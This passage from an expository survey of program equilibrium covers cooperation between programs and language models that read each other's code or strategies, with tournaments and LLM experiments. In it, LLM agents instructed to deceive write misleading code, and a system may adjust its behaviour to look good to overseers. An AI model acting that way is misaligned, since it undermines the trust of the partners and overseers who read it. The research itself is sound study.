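The theorem covers the case in which players learn nothing useful about each other. To study what happens as they learn more, Duclaux and colleagues calculated every equilibrium among eight programs at different levels of information. Four of the programs were DupocBot, CupodBot (which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects), an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The other four decide by simulating how the opponent treats other programs. For example, TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent would do to an unconditional cooperator. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, with 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

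They measured *transparency* as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, when the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs. Learning which half of the eight the opponent belongs to gives a transparency of 1/3, because identifying it takes three such halvings. They also compared two kinds of information. One made programs with similar behavior hard to tell apart, and the other did the same for programs with similar code.

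They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in all of them, and in most it coexisted with TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator, which scored as well as DupocBot once the defectors were gone.

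At lower levels of transparency, the result depended on how cautious the programs were. This table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Programs that behave alike are hard to tell apart | Programs with similar code are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
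| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium too, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed to identify their opponents exactly.

Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions all involved information about behaviour and occurred in three narrow ranges: at a transparency of 0.03 with a caution of 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 with a caution of 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution of 0.9. Populations in these ranges kept cycling among four programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and both players cooperated in about 20 per cent of encounters. Cooperation could therefore disappear again as transparency rose.

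The single threshold also depends on an unsolved problem, which is whether DupocBot can prove, within its limit on proof length, that another search with the same limit will fail. These results assume it cannot. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them where it is impossible. The experiment therefore shows that a large increase in information helps these eight programs, but not that every increase does.

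### Knowing only how similar the partner is

An agent may not know what kind of partner it faces, yet know that the two of them are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives each pair of players a similarity *b* between 0 and 1, which is the probability a player assigns to its partner making the same change if the player switches strategies. A pair of identical strategies is in equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by switching, given that probability.

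When the similarity *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose whatever is best for both. For values in between, if both players are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to defection gets 3 − 2*b* on average, which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *b* is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation gets 2*b* on average, which is better than the 1 from mutual defection if *b* is more than 1/2. Cooperation is therefore the only stable choice when *b* is more than 1/2.

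This argument treats a player's own choice as evidence about its partner's, so a causal decision theorist would reject it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute by having each player submit a program and giving both programs a noisy measure of how different they are. A player who changes its program also changes the measure that the other program receives, so its choice causally affects what its partner does.

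In the simplest example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if the score it receives is no higher than that threshold. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1 and the scores lie between 0.1 and 1.1. That player's program then defects when its score is above 0.9, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and the other program defects when its score is above 1, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

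With the payoffs used here, if the first player lowers its threshold, it gains 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.2 because its partner also cooperates less, so it ends up neither better nor worse off. If each player's cooperation were worth 3 to the other instead of 2, the first player would lose 0.1 overall by lowering its threshold.

If errors follow a bell curve, with small errors more common than large ones, the thresholds in equilibrium can be no higher than the curve's peak, so each program cooperates at most half the time. Whatever the distribution of errors, the two players must also choose the same threshold, and pairs of programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

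Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single score of how much the players differ can support every outcome that full transparency can, including unequal ones, if any measure of difference is allowed. More natural measures support fewer outcomes. If the measure treats both players alike, rates copies as most similar and meets one further condition, then the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

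Finding such an equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, with each network learning the best response to the other. Pairs that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. On a scale where mutual defection scored −5 and full cooperation −1, the 28 pairs averaged about −2.8.

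### How strongly one player must respond to the other

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study players who adjust their behaviour gradually. Each player *i* sets a number, θᵢ, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 1/2. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's setting. If γ is 0, neither responds at all.

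Both players start near 0, so each cooperates about half the time, and each then repeatedly changes its own number in whichever direction raises its payoff. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Todorov and colleagues prove that the players start moving towards cooperation if γ is greater than

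(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

and towards defection if it is smaller. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or one half.

One half recurs because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 in this game and raises its partner's by 2. A player therefore gains by cooperating less unless its partner's cooperation falls by at least half as much. The player who lowered its threshold to 0.9 defected 20 per cent of the time and its partner 10 per cent, so it neither gained nor lost. Gauthier's minimum ratio of 2 follows from the same payoffs. In a population of constrained maximizers, a player who becomes a straightforward maximizer reduces its own cooperation from *p* to 0 and its partners' from *p* to *q*. The change lowers its payoff only if *p* − *q* is more than half of *p*, which means that *p* is more than twice *q*.

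Todorov and colleagues give the stag hunt a threshold of 0 or less, which means cooperation needs no coupling, but this holds only if hunting hare is not risk-dominant. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hunting hare is risk-dominant, and the formula again gives a threshold of one half. If a hare is worth only 1, the threshold falls to −1/2.

Passing the threshold of one half guarantees only that the players start out moving toward cooperation. Suppose that γ is 0.75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that each player can choose any number from −5 to 5. If both choose 5, they almost always cooperate and get about 2 each. But a player who switched to −5 would cooperate only 22 per cent of the time, while its partner would still cooperate 78 per cent of the time. The player who switched would get about 2.3 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium even though γ is above the threshold.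 When γ is 1, the two players always cooperate with equal probability, so neither can gain by switching.

Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks determine how each player responds. The threshold then applies to a player's sensitivity to its partner's number divided by its sensitivity to its own. When this ratio started at 1.5, the players learned to cooperate. When both sensitivities started at 0 and the players had to learn them too, they did not reliably become responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

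## What happened when programs and language models read each other

Theorists wrote most of the programs described so far and analysed them on paper. In a few tournaments and experiments, entrants or language models wrote the strategies instead. These trials test whether conditional cooperators can recognise each other when nobody has designed them to match.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, the online forum LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with the payoffs used here. Each entrant submitted a function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. A program that gave no valid answer scored no more than if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored no more than if the program had defected, so nobody could gain by failing to answer. Each program played every other program once.

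The tournament had 21 entries. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Sy's defected 80 per cent of the time, and the other two did so half the time. The average score was about 29, whereas each program would have scored 40 if all 21 had cooperated with each other.

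Random programs did well partly because many entries tested an opponent by running its code. A random program may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. Repeated simulations would have revealed the randomness, but few entrants had expected so many random opponents.

Other programs did not work as intended. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code. Another cooperated with unconditional defectors and defected against itself. Its author noticed this before the deadline but submitted it anyway. One commenter thought that the most ambitious entrants had prepared for programs as elaborate as their own and neglected the simple ones, which included three unconditional cooperators.

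Luck also affected the ranking. The three unconditional cooperators scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the average scores put the programs in a different order:

| Program's author | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators |
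| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every original game |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random 80 per cent of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 | Tested how its opponent behaved |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Moved at random, with even odds |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Moved at random, with even odds |

Defecting often therefore helped more than randomness itself. Selbram's 34 points mean that seven of its 20 opponents cooperated when it defected. Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1.

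Few entrants managed to write an unexploitable program that also recognised other cooperators. Defecting scored well because the pool contained so many exploitable programs, so these results don't show that conditional cooperation fails once programs can read each other. Several commenters expected the random programs to do badly in a second tournament, because an opponent can easily check for them and defect.

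### The 2014 tournament

The next tournament, in 2014, hid the source code and let programs simulate each other safely. A program could run its opponent from any history of play, or against a different partner, and stop the simulation after a set time. Matches now lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each stage eliminated the lower-scoring half of the programs, until one remained or the survivors tied.

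Both players know the match ends after round 100. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both have a reason to defect then. Cooperating in round 99 therefore cannot earn cooperation in round 100, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round, as it did for Hume's two farmers. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's previous move, has no defence against a defection in the last round.

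Simulation lets a program punish a late defection before it happens. One participant gave this example of a rule:

- If either player has ever defected, defect.
- In round 98, simulate the opponent in rounds 99 and 100. If it would defect in either, or the simulation takes too long, defect now.
- Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points immediately but loses at least 4 over the last two rounds. If an opponent plans to wait until round 99 or 100 to defect, the program defects from round 98 onwards. An opponent therefore does best by cooperating throughout, for a total of 300 points. Two copies of the program also cooperate throughout. Their simulations end because the program runs a simulation only in round 98, and the rounds it simulates come later.

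Eleven programs took part, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs tied for first place. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. The tournament's one unconditional defector never survived the first stage.

A program called TatForTit won another 32 runs by defecting just before its rivals did. Against one of them, it finished with 298 points to 293, when both could have had 300. It gave up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 7, which makes sense in an elimination contest but not for a player who cares only about its own payoff.

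Players in the 2014 tournament could also respond to earlier moves, so the success of cooperation that year does not show that simulation would have made cooperation succeed in 2013. One program that never simulated anything had the second-highest average score in the first stage. It played tit for tat and defected against any opponent that had departed from tit for tat.

### Can a language model tell what a program will do?

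Language models can read code without running it or proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well they understand it, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They removed comments from some versions and replaced every name in others with meaningless strings, so that a model could not rely on a label such as "tit for tat".

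| Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct after reasoning | Correct after reasoning, with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini (always reasons) | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The models made more mistakes on programs that moved at random, which had also caused trouble in 2013. Newer models have since overtaken all those in the table.

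An accuracy of 88 per cent could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent recognises 88 per cent of cooperators and mistakes 12 per cent of defectors for cooperators. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, its partner expects 1.76 from being a cooperator and 1.24 from being a defector.

However, the test leaves out the hardest part of the problem. An unconditional cooperator always makes the same move, so predicting how a program will treat it is not circular. The test also puts unconditional cooperators and tit for tat in the same category, although only tit for tat punishes a defector.

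### Programs that language models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs for two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent takes one, so a player cooperates by taking only its own colour.

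All the agents used the model Kimi K2, but their instructions differed. Some had to maximize their payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception, including misleading code. Each pair played ten matches. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results, then rewrote its own program. The programs could also read each other's current code during a match. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

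Every type of agent did best against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. According to its classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, and only they regularly used code that seemed designed to mislead.

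The programs relied on their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, increasingly responding to moves instead. The agents still adapted to each other between matches, and GPT-4o judged that only 9.9 per cent of later programs were unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat.

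Because the matches were repeated, it is hard to tell what code reading contributed. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation without it, as in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), where models designed strategies for ordinary 1,000-round matches. A one-shot game would separate the effect of code reading from that of repetition, because a program could respond only to its opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive agents. The same model could lead to either result, depending on its instructions and which type was common at the start.

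### Strategies in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaces code with short documents in ordinary English, one for each strategy, and removes the repetition. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with the other player or takes all of it. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays dictator once against each strategy, including a copy of itself.

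Each strategy in a pair plays both roles, so the two decisions together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player who already has more. With a sum of 60, a dictator who shares loses 0.68 units of value and the other player gains 3.43, about five times as much. Conditional cooperation is therefore easier to sustain than in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Sharing is worthwhile if it raises the partner's chance of sharing by at least a fifth, whereas cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here requires an increase of at least a half.

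The model Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions among nine strategies:

| Strategy | When it shares | Score | Strategies that took from it when it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the other would share with it | 59.1 | None |
| Cooperation coalition | If the other is cooperative but not too generous | 59.0 | None |
| Chivalry | If the other would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 | None |
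| Conditional cooperator | If the other follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.3 | Chivalry |
| Anti-exploiter | If the other seems kind or cooperative | 55.6 | Cooperation coalition |
| Universalizability | If copies of the other would share among themselves | 55.6 | Cooperation coalition |
| Intelligence | If the other's choice depends in a complex way on its partner | 52.9 | Cooperation coalition, Chivalry |
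| Generous | Always | 48.1 | Four strategies |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 | None |

All seven conditional strategies shared with their own copies and took from Selfish. Both sides shared in 15 of the 21 pairings between different conditional strategies. The three highest scorers were the only conditional strategies that no other strategy exploited. Strategies that judged the other side's general character did worse, because a document can look cooperative even if its author would take from the reader.

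When conditional cooperators failed to cooperate with each other, it was usually because they treated third parties differently. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because their generosity supports defectors. Danielson gave the same reason for exploiting them. Chivalry takes from anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators. The two strategies therefore take from each other, even though each interprets the other correctly and both are willing to cooperate.

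Glass also simulated how populations of these strategies would change. When selection was strong, about 80 per cent of random starting populations settled on Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous almost disappeared. The others settled on a group in which Chivalry protected Generous. Almost everyone shared in both cases, but these results depend on which nine strategies were in the pool.

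### How the model resolved the circle

Two Mirrors can both share or both take and still follow their rules, like the two agents who copy each other. The model chose sharing. Glass publishes the model's reasoning for a related case, Mirror against Universalizability, in which it had to decide whether a population of Mirrors would share. Its reasons were that nothing in the Mirrors' rule favours taking and that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate with each other.

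Glass acknowledges that logic does not require this answer, but defends it as the author's likely intention, since somebody who writes "I will treat you as you would treat me" probably wants two such players to cooperate. The model therefore supplies the kind of default that Philipps had to add to Danielson's rule, though two FairBots do not need one.

Chivalry avoids the circularity by checking how the other strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, whose behaviour is already known. Universalizability checks how the other strategy treats copies of itself, which settles many cases, but not a population of Mirrors.

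A default works only if both sides apply the same one. Glass had two other models repeat the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original model in 79 of 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. In all three models' decisions, two Mirrors shared, and the disagreements concerned borderline judgements about other strategies' norms. This is encouraging, but the models may agree because they learned from similar texts. Two organisations using different interpreters would still need a reason to expect the same reading from both.

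The game also does not show how models would behave as players, because the model only carries out strategies that others have written. Glass cites *CoopEval* (2026), in which Tewolde and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in one-shot games. Glass suggests that such models might cooperate if they could read each other's strategies, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

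### Does a prediction count as verification?

A language model can understand two differently worded strategies that CliqueBot would treat as unrelated. It can also judge code that is too complicated for DupocBot to analyse. But its accuracy in a test applies only to the texts in that test. The people who wrote the 239 programs were not trying to fool a language model, and Glass's rules forbid secret signals between strategies. An opponent with more at stake could try many versions of a text until the model misread one. If both players could always find such a text, then by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations, reading would support no more cooperation than the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma does.

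A proof in a sound system gives the opponent's author no such opening. Both methods still require that the text being examined is the one that will determine the opponent's actions. The tournaments and experiments guaranteed this by running the submitted programs or applying the submitted documents. Outside a game, as Glass points out, people would have to investigate a system that may be adjusting its behaviour to look good to them.

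The two methods can also work together. A language model could use its understanding of a program to write a likely proof, which an agent like DupocBot could check instead of searching for one. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean partly so that a computer could check automatically generated proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not ask their models for proofs, and they leave open whether code written by language models could be checked by proof.
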